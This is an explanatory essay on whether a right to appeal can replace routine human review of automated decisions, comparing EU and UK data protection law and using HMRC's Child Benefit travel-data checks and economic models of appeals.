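# Can a right to appeal replace routine human review of automated decisions?

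## Two ways of putting a human check on an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person in which no human takes a meaningful part. A computer makes it by applying fixed rules or a statistical model to data about that person. Public bodies use automated decisions to grant or refuse benefits, calculate tax and issue fines. Companies use them to turn down loan applications, screen job candidates and set pay. Some of these decisions are wrong, and a wrong one can cost someone a month's rent, so many legal systems require some kind of human check.

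Lawmakers can put a human check on an automated decision in broadly two ways. They can require an official to look at every case before the decision takes effect, or they can let the decision take effect at once and have an official look only at the cases in which somebody objects. The choice determines who has to find a mistake and who bears the consequences in the meantime.

### The same benefit cut under both arrangements

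In an invented case, Anna draws a monthly child allowance, which the law gives only to residents. In May the benefits agency compares its list of recipients with airline passenger records and finds that Anna flew abroad in January, with no record of a return flight. Its program counts more than twelve weeks of absence and marks her allowance to stop. But Anna was away for ten days. She flew back to an airport just across the border and took a bus home.

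Suppose first that the agency uses routine human review, meaning that an official checks every decision of a given kind before it takes effect, whether or not anyone asks. An official opens Anna's file, sees the flight record, and checks the payroll records, which show wages from a local employer every month since January. He closes the case, and Anna keeps her allowance without ever learning that it was in question. But he might instead be in a hurry, trust the match and approve the cut. Or Anna might be self-employed, in which case the payroll records would be empty and he would have no evidence to weigh against the missing flight.

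Now suppose the agency relies on appeal on request, in which a human reconsiders the decision only if the affected person asks. The allowance stops that night. Anna gets a letter with the reason, the date of the last payment and instructions for objecting. She sends in her payslips and the bus ticket. An official, who now has both the payroll records and Anna's evidence, reverses the cut and pays the arrears. But if Anna doesn't open the letter, can't follow it, or assumes the agency knows what it is doing, the cut stands and no official looks at her file.

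The cut is an adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, cuts, ends or claims back something, or imposes a penalty. Anna's reply is an act of contestation, which covers anything a person does to dispute an automated decision, from a phone call to a lawsuit. An appeal on request may go to another official inside the agency or to an outside tribunal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found agreement that the ability to contest a decision protects individuals, but no consensus on what that ability consists of. The paper distinguishes it from what computer scientists call recourse, the ability to get a different answer from a model by changing something about oneself, such as paying off a debt before applying for a loan again. Recourse assumes that the model was right the first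 time, whereas Anna has nothing to change about herself and needs the agency to correct what it has wrong about her.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, has run something close to both versions. It also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In a 2024 pilot described in the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the Home Office compared the records of 200,000 claimants with airline data and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for twelve weeks or longer. Experienced staff then searched payroll tax records for signs of a job in the UK. This took judgement, because an occupational pension or a directorship can look like employment but is much weaker evidence of where somebody lives. The check removed 12% of the matches, and those claimants continued to receive their money. HMRC opened enquiries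 on 3,656 others, suspended their payments and asked them for proof of residence.

HMRC had to use temporary staff for the wider rollout in August 2025. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. By October it had suspended payments and sent letters in 23,794 cases. John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, has since told a parliamentary committee that claimants were eligible all along in some 14,400 of about 23,700 closed cases, or roughly three in five. They included people who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic.

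The missing check does not explain all of this. The Home Office data in the rollout went back five years instead of one, which nobody at HMRC had planned, and HMRC sent travellers to other European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The pilot had problems too, since HMRC found only 61% of the claimants in its enquiries ineligible, even after experienced staff had weeded the list. But the missing check does seem to have contributed, because after HMRC brought back a simplified version that autumn, it had automatically restored payments to around 40% of eligible claimants by mid-November, by its own account. Checking the same records earlier would have spared thousands of families the suspension, though far from all of them.

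The National Audit Office does not describe the scheme as fully automated. The scheme also differed from Anna's case in an important way, because HMRC's letter demanded proof and officials decided each case after a reply arrived or none came. A claimant who disagreed with the decision could then ask for a reconsideration or appeal. Since March 2026, staff have again checked payroll records at the start, and claimants have a month to prove their eligibility before HMRC suspends payments.

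### "Human involvement" and "human intervention"

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses separate terms for the two kinds of check in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of a consultation draft on automated decision-making. "Human involvement" means the part people play while an organisation is still deciding, and "human intervention" means a review that a person carries out afterwards because the individual concerned asked for one.

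Two examples in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) show the difference between human involvement and human intervention. In the first, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who has been late several times, and the HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This is human involvement, so the warning is not an automated decision. In the second, a bank's system uses spending habits and repayment history to decide whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and nobody at the bank looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result. The bank's decision is solely automated, and anything staff do after a challenge is human intervention.

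The ICO asks almost the same of reviewers in human involvement and human intervention. They need the authority to change the outcome, enough training to understand the system and its limits, and access to the data behind the decision. The only difference is that involvement must happen in every case before the organisation applies the decision, while intervention happens afterwards, at the affected person's request. Spot checks therefore count as neither, because an organisation that samples one file in fifty leaves the other forty-nine without a reviewer, and the person whose file is sampled didn't request a review.

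The special rules on automated decisions do not apply if a human takes a meaningful part before the decision is made. If nobody does, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them give their side, give them a human review if they want one and let them contest the outcome. It normally has a month to respond. These duties come from the UK's 2025 reform of its data protection law. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

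The ICO's notion of a decision is narrower than the everyday one. If managers choose in advance which payment cards a shop accepts, and the till merely applies their choice, then in the ICO's view the managers made the decision, not the till. It isn't obvious whether the program made the decision in Anna's case. Her agency could argue that officials wrote the twelve-week rule and the program only counted weeks. She could answer that inferring emigration from a missing flight is an evaluation of her personal data, which is what the ICO looks for. Someone who has lost an allowance is unlikely to care about the distinction, and the debate over appeals makes more sense if it includes fixed rules.

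### Errors that people notice and errors that nobody reports

Anna suffered an error against the person, meaning that the agency took away something the law gives her. She is well placed to notice it because the agency was wrong about a fact of her own life. Other faults are much harder for her to see. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways such decisions go wrong. The individual's record may be inaccurate or incomplete. Developers may have trained the model on biased or irrelevant data, or written rules that do not match the statute. An official may misread the system's recommendation. A probabilistic tool will get some cases wrong even when everyone has done their job. A claimant can spot a wrong address, but hardly any could work out from a refusal letter that the program behind it misstates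 the law.

Errors can also be in a person's favour. Suppose that Anna's neighbour Paul really did move abroad two years ago, by car, and still draws the allowance. Whether he has forgotten about it or knows perfectly well, he will not complain to the agency. HMRC estimates that it lost £270 million, 2% of its Child Benefit spending, to overpayments from fraud and error in 2024–25, and Marks gave the same figure for the following year. Most of this loss comes from claimants not reporting a change in their lives. As the National Audit Office points out, a parent may claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so an overpayment can run for years.

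Appeal on request cannot find these errors in a person's favour. Routine review also misses them unless officials check decisions to pay, because an official who opens only the files marked for a cut will never open Paul's. These errors therefore give no reason to prefer either appeals or a routine check of adverse decisions. An agency that wants to find them needs another method, such as random samples or the data match that started Anna's trouble.

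In practice, reducing one kind of error can increase the other. In autumn 2025 HMRC began to let claimants confirm their eligibility over the phone without documents. HMRC thinks this explains why it confirmed a smaller share of claimants as ineligible in the rollout than in the pilot. If HMRC is right, making it easier to object helped a great many families but probably also let some people who had left the country keep their benefit.

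Errors are also hard to count. In the pilot, HMRC ended payments to claimants who did not reply, and the rollout followed a similar process, so an "ineligible" claimant in its figures may be someone who emigrated or someone who never answered the letter. By the end of April 2026 there had been around 300 reconsiderations, about 3% of some 9,500 findings of ineligibility. The figures do not distinguish, among the rest, between claimants who had no case and those who gave up.

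### What the check is for

Even if a right to appeal and routine human review caught exactly the same mistakes, there would still be grounds for preferring one, because people want a human check for more than one reason. In *Binary Governance*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski (2019) identifies three kinds of concern behind calls to regulate algorithmic decisions. Instrumental concerns are about consequences such as error and bias, dignitary concerns are about the person's dignity and autonomy, and justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate. The corresponding purposes of a human check are finding errors, treating the person with respect and holding the decision-maker to account.

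When routine review works, it protects Anna from errors, and she loses nothing. It does little else for her, since nobody gives her reasons or hears her, and she never learns that the agency suspected her of drawing money from abroad.

If Anna appeals, she gets reasons and a hearing, but only after she has lost the money and has to prove where she lives. *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, an article by the Northern Irish news site The Detail, quotes an internal HMRC document that defended immediate suspension partly because it would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". The agency was using the claimant's loss to check its own data. One can defend that as efficient, but it is hard to defend as respectful, particularly as HMRC had expected around 64% of the cases to be ineligible and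 the eventual figure was 39%.

Accountability means that somebody at the agency has to justify treating a missing flight as evidence of emigration, and has to answer for it when the inference keeps failing. Routine review and a right to appeal can both produce evidence of such failures, through officials' overrides or successful appeals. The ICO tells organisations to track these outcomes because frequent changes by reviewers may indicate a faulty system, and Landau and colleagues propose that agencies redesign or even withdraw a system that draws a high rate of challenges. However, this depends on agencies recording the outcomes. HMRC's performance measures centred on compliance, and it could not tell the National Audit Office how long eligible families had waited on average to get their payments back.

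Kaminski concludes that no single approach can deal with all three concerns. She thinks only individual rights fully address dignity and justification, while error and bias also require oversight of the whole system. If she is right, evidence on error rates, which is most of what researchers can measure, is not enough to choose between an appeal and a routine check.

Some people argue that a right to appeal can replace routine human review of adverse automated decisions. They say that officials who must check every case mostly approve what the machine proposes, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and that their time does more good on disputed cases. Others argue that many people with a good case never appeal, and that those who do appeal bear the loss while they wait. A third group holds that appeals can replace routine review only if the system was designed from the start so that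 people can easily question and change its decisions. Lyons and colleagues credit the researcher Almada with naming this approach "contestability by design".

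## Laws that already make appeal the main safeguard

In the UK, a right to appeal has already replaced routine human review for many automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may let a computer make most decisions that seriously affect people, as long as those people can ask for a human to review the decision afterwards. The European Union, whose rule the UK shared until then, still generally bars such decisions and lets appeals replace routine review only in certain exceptions.

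### The EU's bar and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on somebody or affect them to a similar degree. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects. For the vaguer second category, the GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

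A French law of 1978 barred courts from judging a person's behaviour based on automated processing alone. In 1995 an EU directive turned this rule into a general right not to be subject to automated decisions, which the GDPR kept in Article 22. The article can be read as a right that people have to invoke, in which case companies may automate until somebody objects, and the right works as a form of appeal on request. It can also be read as a prohibition, which would require a human to take part in every case unless an exception applies, even when the person affected does not know about the GDPR.

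In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition on significant decisions made solely by computer. They also required more than a token review by a human, so an official who approves every score the computer produces does not satisfy the rule. This reading in effect requires routine human review. The EU's Court of Justice made that requirement harder to avoid in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank or landlord "draws strongly" on it. A loan refusal can therefore involve Article 22 even if a bank employee signs it.

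The bar has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person gives explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. In these cases, EU law already allows a right to appeal to replace routine human review. For example, a lender that relies on the contract exception can have a program refuse a loan, and nobody has to look at the application unless the applicant asks.

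Anna, the parent in the earlier example whose child allowance stopped because of a missing flight record, has no contract with the benefits agency, and she can hardly consent freely when she needs the money. The agency would therefore have to rely on a law that authorises the program to decide. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them as it does for contract and consent. Whether Anna can insist that a person review her case, and how soon, then depends mostly on her country's legislation.

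The European Commission has tried to change the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, but has made little progress with the member states. The digital rights group EDRi welcomed the first compromise draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the member states appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* covers GDPR amendments including those on pseudonymised data, scientific research and breach notices. It does not mention Article 22, but it may leave some changes out. Article 22 is unchanged for now, but the matter is still open because talks with the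 European Parliament start only when its members have their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### What the UK kept when it lifted the bar

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own copy of the GDPR, including Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. The change applies only to decisions from 5 February 2026 onwards (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

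An organisation no longer has to fit a decision into one of the three exceptions. It can now rely on almost any of the legal grounds for processing personal data (Leiu 2026, *Automated decision-making*). In return, when a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

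The EU requires the last three under the contract and consent exceptions. The UK has added information to the list, which matters because people can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. In the EU, according to Rijo, most people find out that a computer decided their case by using their general right to see the data an organisation holds on them.

The UK also applies the safeguards to every significant decision of this kind, whatever the legal ground. In the UK, Anna would have a right to human review even if the benefits legislation did not provide one. But she would no longer have the default rule that a person must take a meaningful part before the agency stops her money.

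Parliament kept the bar for special category data, which includes information about health and ethnicity. An organisation may not leave a significant decision to a program that uses any such data unless one of two conditions holds. The first is that the person has explicitly agreed to the use of all the data on which the decision is based. The second is that there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

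If Anna received a disability allowance and the program used her medical records as well as her flight history, the agency would need her consent or a law that met the public interest test. This is much closer to the EU's position, which also allows such data in automated decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. The rule protects sick and disabled claimants, but a government that wants to automate their benefits can pass a law allowing it. The four safeguards would still apply.

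The Act also bars organisations from taking solely automated significant decisions on the ground of "recognised legitimate interest". This new ground for using data covers purposes that the law approves in advance as being in the public interest. Police and other law enforcement bodies have parallel rules, under which they may sometimes withhold the safeguards if a human reconsiders the decision soon afterwards.

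### Who reviews, and how quickly

Section 80 sets no deadline, but draft guidance that the ICO published on 31 March 2026 gives organisations one month to answer. They can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, provided they tell the person within the first month and explain why. These limits match the GDPR's general time limits for requests about personal data. An organisation may therefore lawfully take three months to answer, and none of the four safeguards suspends the decision in the meantime.

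The Act gives a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the decision, so the reviewer can be a colleague of the people who bought or built the system. Benefit claimants may also be able to go to a tribunal under other laws, but Article 22C doesn't create one, and people turned down by a private company may have no comparable body to go to.

The ICO wants the reviewer to consider the data the system used and any new evidence from the person, and it wants the organisation to record how the review was done. Its rule that spot checks do not count as human intervention seems right. If Anna already knows the agency has made a mistake, the chance that somebody will sample her file is of little use to her.

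Another program cannot be the only reviewer when a person uses the right to human intervention. The Act does not say who must decide when a person uses the separate right to contest a decision. This may matter little in practice, because the ICO expects people to use the rights together whenever they challenge a decision.

A more serious gap may be in how the ICO describes the review. It asks human reviewers to "assess and review any reconsideration of the decision before it is applied", which could be read as allowing software to prepare the new decision and a person to approve it. Blind approval would not be enough, because the person must have the authority and discretion to change the result. But an organisation that worked this way would recreate the situation that makes routine review unreliable, in which an official sees a machine's proposal and must decide whether to disagree.

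### The line between a human decision and an automated one

If an official properly reviewed Anna's case before the cut, the UK safeguards do not apply, and she has no right under Article 22C to another review. Much therefore depends on how an organisation classifies its own decisions. If it wrongly believes its staff are making them, it will probably not tell people that they can ask for human review.

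The ICO found signs of this in recruitment. Between March 2025 and January 2026 it gathered information from more than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily. Inside Privacy reports that many of them described their software as supporting human decisions, while the ICO's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement. The ICO concluded that candidates may be entitled to more safeguards than employers provide. Volunteers are not a representative sample, but employers who come forward to a regulator are probably more careful than average, if anything.

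Whether a decision counts as significant can be just as hard to settle, because the same decision, such as freezing a bank account, may seriously harm one person and do little harm to another. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can tell the two groups apart. Leiu notes that the draft now mentions algorithmic recommendations and dynamic pricing among the effects that might make a decision significant, so the right to human intervention could apply more widely than many companies assume.

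Under Article 22D, ministers may also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which decisions have a similarly significant effect. They can add to the four safeguards but cannot use this power to amend Article 22C. However, they could reduce appeals without amending it. If regulations accepted a brief glance by an official as meaningful involvement, Article 22C would no longer apply to the decisions concerned, and people would be left with a poor routine review and no right under that article to a better one. Ministers could also use the power to rule that such glances don't count.

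The ICO's interpretation is not final either. Its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in July it was still drafting the guidance, with publication due in winter 2026. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September, though it still uses the initials ICO. In mid-November, its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming.

Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO was taking evidence for it until 20 November. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, but courts will then have to take it into account, which gives it more force than guidance.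 The four safeguards are settled law, but details such as what makes a review adequate may still change until the code takes effect.

### Platform workers and benefit claimants elsewhere

The EU has gone in the opposite direction from the UK for people who work through apps. Its Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide on terminations and gives workers the right to a review on request. Member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. Rijo gives a driver locked out by fraud software as a typical example of an automated decision, and links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

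The directive combines routine human decisions with appeals, at least for the most damaging decisions. The obvious justification is that a driver who loses an account can lose a whole income overnight, and a successful appeal weeks later won't pay the bills that fell due in between. The same reasoning seems to apply to a family that lives on benefits.

New Zealand's government is moving towards more automation in that area. Its Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill was due for its first reading on 29 May 2026. The Green Party (2026), which opposes the bill and may overstate its scope, says it would permit automated decisions on any benefit matter. The party's spokesperson, Ricardo Menéndez March, objected that a computer cannot judge "whether the rules even fit the situation in front of it".

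His objection is about discretion, not errors of fact like the one in Anna's case. A program might apply every rule correctly to a claimant whose circumstances nobody anticipated when writing the rules. An appeal could bring human judgement to such a case, but only if the claimant asks for it and the reviewer is allowed to depart from the standard result. In the UK, the ICO insists that reviewers have discretion to alter a decision, which partly meets the second condition, though they still have to apply the benefit rules as they stand.

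The table compares the EU and UK rules. It treats Article 22, the EU's general rule, as a prohibition, which is how the data protection authorities read it.

| Rule | May the decision be fully automated? | Who triggers the human? | Within what time? | May the reviewer be a machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, general rule | No | Nobody has to ask | Before the decision | No; a human must take a meaningful part |
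| EU GDPR, contract or consent exception | Yes | The affected person | One month, or up to three in complex cases | No |
| EU GDPR, exception for decisions authorised by law | Yes | Depends on the authorising law | Depends on the authorising law | Depends on the authorising law |
| UK, most personal data | Yes | The affected person | One month, or up to three in complex cases (draft guidance) | No, though software may be able to prepare the review |
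| UK, special category data | Only with explicit consent, or with a substantial public interest plus a contract or legal authority | Nobody has to ask, unless one of these conditions permits automation; then the affected person | Before the decision; after an automated one, as for other data | No, with the same doubt about software |
| EU Platform Work Directive, terminations | No | Nobody has to ask; workers can also request a review afterwards | Before the termination | No; a human must decide |

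## The case for replacing routine review with appeals

The UK's reform is easiest to defend if people lose little when an organisation stops checking every decision in advance. Supporters of appeals think this is the case, and their first argument is that routine checks work badly.

### What an official adds to the machine's decision

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills and official guidance, on how people should oversee the algorithms that governments use. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green also reviewed research on how people work with algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of it suggests people cannot reliably do any of the things these policies ask of them.

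Part of the explanation is automation bias. An official may approve a cut that the file contradicts, or overlook a problem because the program did not flag it. Even a diligent official may do this. Suppose that nine in ten of the cuts a program proposes are correct. An official who approves them all is right 90% of the time, and closer checks would mostly confirm what the program found, so approving becomes the sensible default when the queue is long.

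Green wrote before officials could easily have a language model produce a fluent justification for a decision. Such a justification might help them spot a bad decision, or it might make one look better than it is. The ICO's more recent findings on recruitment suggest that the old problem persists, but they concern whether people took part, not how many errors those people caught.

A weak check can also do harm. Green argues that it gives agencies a false sense of security about flawed systems and lets them, and the companies that sell the systems, shift the blame to junior staff. If an official has clicked "approve" on Anna's cut, the agency can tell her that a person decided her case.

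In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) explain why lawmakers keep making this mistake, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap" after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that a machine is bad at something people do well, such as understanding unusual circumstances, so they add a person and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. But a person and a machine working together have problems of their own, as Anna's case shows. Any official would understand at once what her bus ticket proves, but the one reviewing her case sees only the flight record and the program's conclusion, so he has little chance to use his better judgement.

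Crootof and colleagues also distinguish nine roles that lawmakers may want a human to play in a process. These include correcting errors, giving reasons, respecting the affected person's dignity and bearing responsibility. An official needs time and independent evidence to correct errors, but not to bear responsibility. Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to decide which role they want and then to regulate the human and the machine as one system, much as regulators already do with railways and nuclear reactors.

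None of these scholars concludes that appeals should replace routine review. Crootof and colleagues decline to say which decisions machines should make, partly because they disagree among themselves. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable, as the legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued, but he warns against simply dropping human oversight and relying on the machine. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human check works, and to get approval after a public review before using the algorithm. Supporters of appeals can therefore use his evidence against routine review, but they need a separate argument for appeals.

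### Moving the human to another place

In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, a discussion outline for a seminar at New York University, the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2025) asks whether a legal right to a human decision should exist at all. He thinks the research on humans "in the loop", meaning people who take part in each decision, does not support a ban on full automation, even if one accepts the EU's reasons for the ban. Human intervention can sometimes make matters worse, he argues, citing the MABA-MABA trap. He also finds that authorities and courts across the EU have applied Article 22 inconsistently, and that the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores added to the confusion. He argues that a single rule for lending, health care, public services and employment will be either too general to produce consistent results or too detailed to fit every field.

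He would replace the broad ban with human involvement at three other points. People "before the loop" help shape a system in advance, for example when an employer has to consult its workers about new software. People "after the loop" handle appeals against individual decisions on request. People "above the loop" regularly review the system's overall effects. Adams-Prassl is blunter in the abstract of a separate paper, *The Right to a Human Decision*, which concludes that the right has failed on every ground people have offered for it, from accuracy to dignity.

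His proposal would let appeals, combined with two other kinds of oversight, replace routine review for many decisions. He also allows for bans on automating particular decisions, such as dismissing a worker. The Platform Work Directive, which contains several ideas from an earlier blueprint by him and his colleagues, requires a human to make that decision.

### Letting the affected person choose the cases

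The economic argument for appeals comes from older work on courts. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) asked why the state lets the losing side appeal when it could spend the money on better trials. He argued that the losing side often knows whether the court made a mistake, while the state does not. A better trial costs more in every case, but an appeals court hears only the cases people bring to it. If those people are mostly victims of error, the state can correct many errors cheaply. For the same reason, he would let the parties start an appeal rather than have the higher court pick cases. For a benefits agency, routine human review resembles the better trial because it adds a cost to every case.

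Some invented numbers show how the sorting works. Suppose the cut would cost Anna 1,000 euros. If the agency was wrong, an appeal has an 80% chance of success, so it is worth 800 euros to her on average. If the agency was right, a reviewer might still restore the money by mistake in one case out of ten, so an appeal is worth only 100 euros. Suppose also that appealing costs anyone 300 euros in time and trouble. Anna appeals, and a claimant who really has emigrated does not bother. In general, only people with wrong decisions appeal when

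q × g < c < r × g

where g is the money at stake, c is the cost of appealing, r is the chance of success against a wrong decision and q is the chance of success against a correct one.

The cost of appealing will not always fall between the two values. If it were 50 euros, people who had emigrated would appeal too, but a fee of 100 euros would deter them. If it were 900 euros, even Anna would not appeal, but a subsidy of 300 euros would be enough for her to do so. In the model, some fee or subsidy can always bring the cost between the two values, as long as reviewers are more likely to reverse wrong decisions than right ones.

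The appeals process is then worth having if the harm from an uncorrected error is greater than the cost of an appeal plus the average harm that remains after it. If an error does 2,000 euros of harm, an appeal costs society 500 euros and reviewers correct 80% of errors, appeals reduce the total cost of each error from 2,000 to 900 euros. A state with a good appeals process should therefore also spend less on getting the first decision right than it otherwise would. This is the strongest theoretical argument for dropping routine review, and it may alarm people who live on benefits.

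The argument assumes that people can tell whether a decision was wrong, and that appealing is hard enough to deter those with weak cases but not those with strong ones. It also assumes that reviewers correct more errors than they create and don't treat the appeal itself as evidence. Anna can tell whether the decision in her case was wrong, but a claimant may have only a letter to go on, whereas a party to a lawsuit has usually followed the evidence through a trial. Appealing is also harder for some people than for others. A fee that deters a confident claimant with a weak case could also stop someone who struggles to read the letter, and a single subsidy might encourage the first to appeal without being enough for the second.

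In the same year, Schwartz raised two objections in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*. He pointed out that Shavell lets people choose whether to appeal but treats the cases that reach the trial courts as given. People also choose whether to go to court, and better trials might change who does. If so, Shavell underestimates what better trials can achieve. An agency with a reliable first check might likewise receive fewer false claims, a gain that a count of corrected errors would not include.

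Schwartz's more damaging objection is that if only victims of error appeal, a judge who understands this will reverse every decision he reviews. People with hopeless cases will then appeal too, and appeals will no longer separate wrong decisions from correct ones. Shavell had seen the problem and suggested that rules of procedure should tell judges to ignore the fact that someone had appealed. Schwartz replied that a rational judge would have no reason to obey once he had the case in front of him.

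Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process”*, defended the assumption as a description of how courts behave. The teachers of civil procedure he consulted agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps grounds for reversal, for an appeal judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason for the ruling. This is a good answer for judges, who have to publish their reasons, but a weaker one for an official who decides in private and whose manager wants the backlog cleared.

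Schwartz doubts that an unjustified appeal costs much more to prepare than a justified one. He may be right about lawsuits, but benefit cases have another way around the problem, at least when the dispute is about a fact. Anna already has payslips, while her neighbour Paul, who really did move abroad, would have to forge them. An official who checks the payslips can tell the two cases apart without inferring anything from the fact that they appealed.

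In practice an agency is more likely to infer the opposite, that someone who didn't object had no case. HMRC treated claimants who never replied this way. The inference would be safe if everyone with a wrong decision objected. But the agency is treating the model's conclusion as a fact about claimants, and those who never opened the letter lose their money as a result.

### The threat of an appeal

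Appeals may also prevent some errors. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) considers a decision-maker who would like to depart from the correct decision but knows that the affected person can appeal. Suppose the law entitles Anna to 1,000 euros in arrears and that an appeal, which she is sure to win, costs her 300 euros. An official who wants to save money can offer her 700 euros, since she would gain nothing by appealing. If he offers 600 euros, she appeals. The threat therefore keeps him within 300 euros of the correct amount, and if appeals were free he would have to pay her in full. When officials can predict who will appeal, they avoid decisions that would be appealed, so the threat works without any appeals. When they can't, some people do appeal, and the worse a reversal is for the official, the closer he stays to the correct decision.

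Shavell compares appeals with random inspections. Inspections deter bad decisions only if they are actually carried out, which costs money even when every decision is correct. He describes appeals as monitoring "from below by an informed party" instead of from above by an uninformed one. Appeals are not always better, though, because inspections with heavy enough penalties can make officials choose exactly the correct decision, while appeals leave room for errors too small to be worth the cost of appealing.

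The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made a similar point about the US Congress in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). They compared active investigation of government agencies to police patrols, and reliance on complaints to fire alarms. They argued that Congress spends less time and effort learning about misconduct when it waits for complaints. But those complaints come from private interests that notice when an agency has acted against them. Unlike a trade association, a parent whose child allowance has stopped has no staff to notice such things.

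The threat of reversal is also one-sided when only one party can appeal. In Shavell's example of US Social Security benefits, claimants do not appeal against payments that are too generous. An automated system has no career that reversals could damage, so the threat has to affect the managers who choose its rules and thresholds, perhaps through a charge on their budget for every reversal.

Even human decision-makers may not take more care when their decisions can be appealed. In *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014) modelled criminal trials in which the first decision-maker cares both about being reversed and about whether the final verdict is right. Decision-makers who mainly fear reversal work harder when an appeal is possible, but those who mainly care about the final verdict may work less because they expect the appeal court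 to catch their mistakes. Appeals can then make verdicts less accurate overall. The managers of a benefits system might also rely on appeals to catch mistakes, especially when releasing a rough program early saves money and each complaint costs them little.

### Counting the corrected errors

When officials review every case, they correct a share h of the wrong decisions. Appeals correct a share a × r, where a is take-up (the share of people wrongly decided against who appeal) and r, as before, is the share of their appeals that succeed. Appeals therefore correct more wrong decisions than routine review only if a × r is greater than h.

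Suppose a program makes 100,000 adverse decisions in a year and 10,000 of them are wrong. Officials who review them all notice 30% of the errors (h = 0.3) and correct 3,000. Now suppose the agency relies on appeals instead, and 10% of the wronged claimants appeal and 80% of those succeed. The agency then hears 1,000 appeals from them and corrects 800 errors. If 2% of the 90,000 people with correct decisions also appeal, that adds 1,800 cases, for a total of 2,800.

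| Arrangement (invented figures) | Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Reviews per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine review, h = 0.3 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 33 |
| Appeals, a = 0.1 and r = 0.8 | 2,800 | 800 | 3.5 |
| Appeals, a = 0.375 and r = 0.8 | 5,550 | 3,000 | 1.9 |

In this example, appeals correct more than nine times as many errors per review as routine review does, but they leave 9,200 people with a wrong decision instead of 7,000. Take-up would have to reach 37.5%, which is h divided by r, for appeals to correct as many errors as routine review. Appeals would also give the agency a misleading picture of how often its decisions are wrong. The reversal rate, meaning the share of appealed decisions that change, would be 29% even if reviewers never reversed a correct decision, while only 10% of all decisions were wrong.

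The break-even point is much lower if routine review is as poor as Green fears. If officials noticed only 5% of the errors, they would correct 500, and appeals would correct more once take-up passed 6.25%. If officials noticed 60%, appeals would need a take-up of 75%. If routine review caught a larger share of errors than reviewers caught in the cases appealed to them, no level of take-up would be enough. Supporters of appeals can argue that this is unlikely when the dispute is about facts, because the reviewer sees evidence, such as the bus ticket, that the official who checks the file in advance does not.

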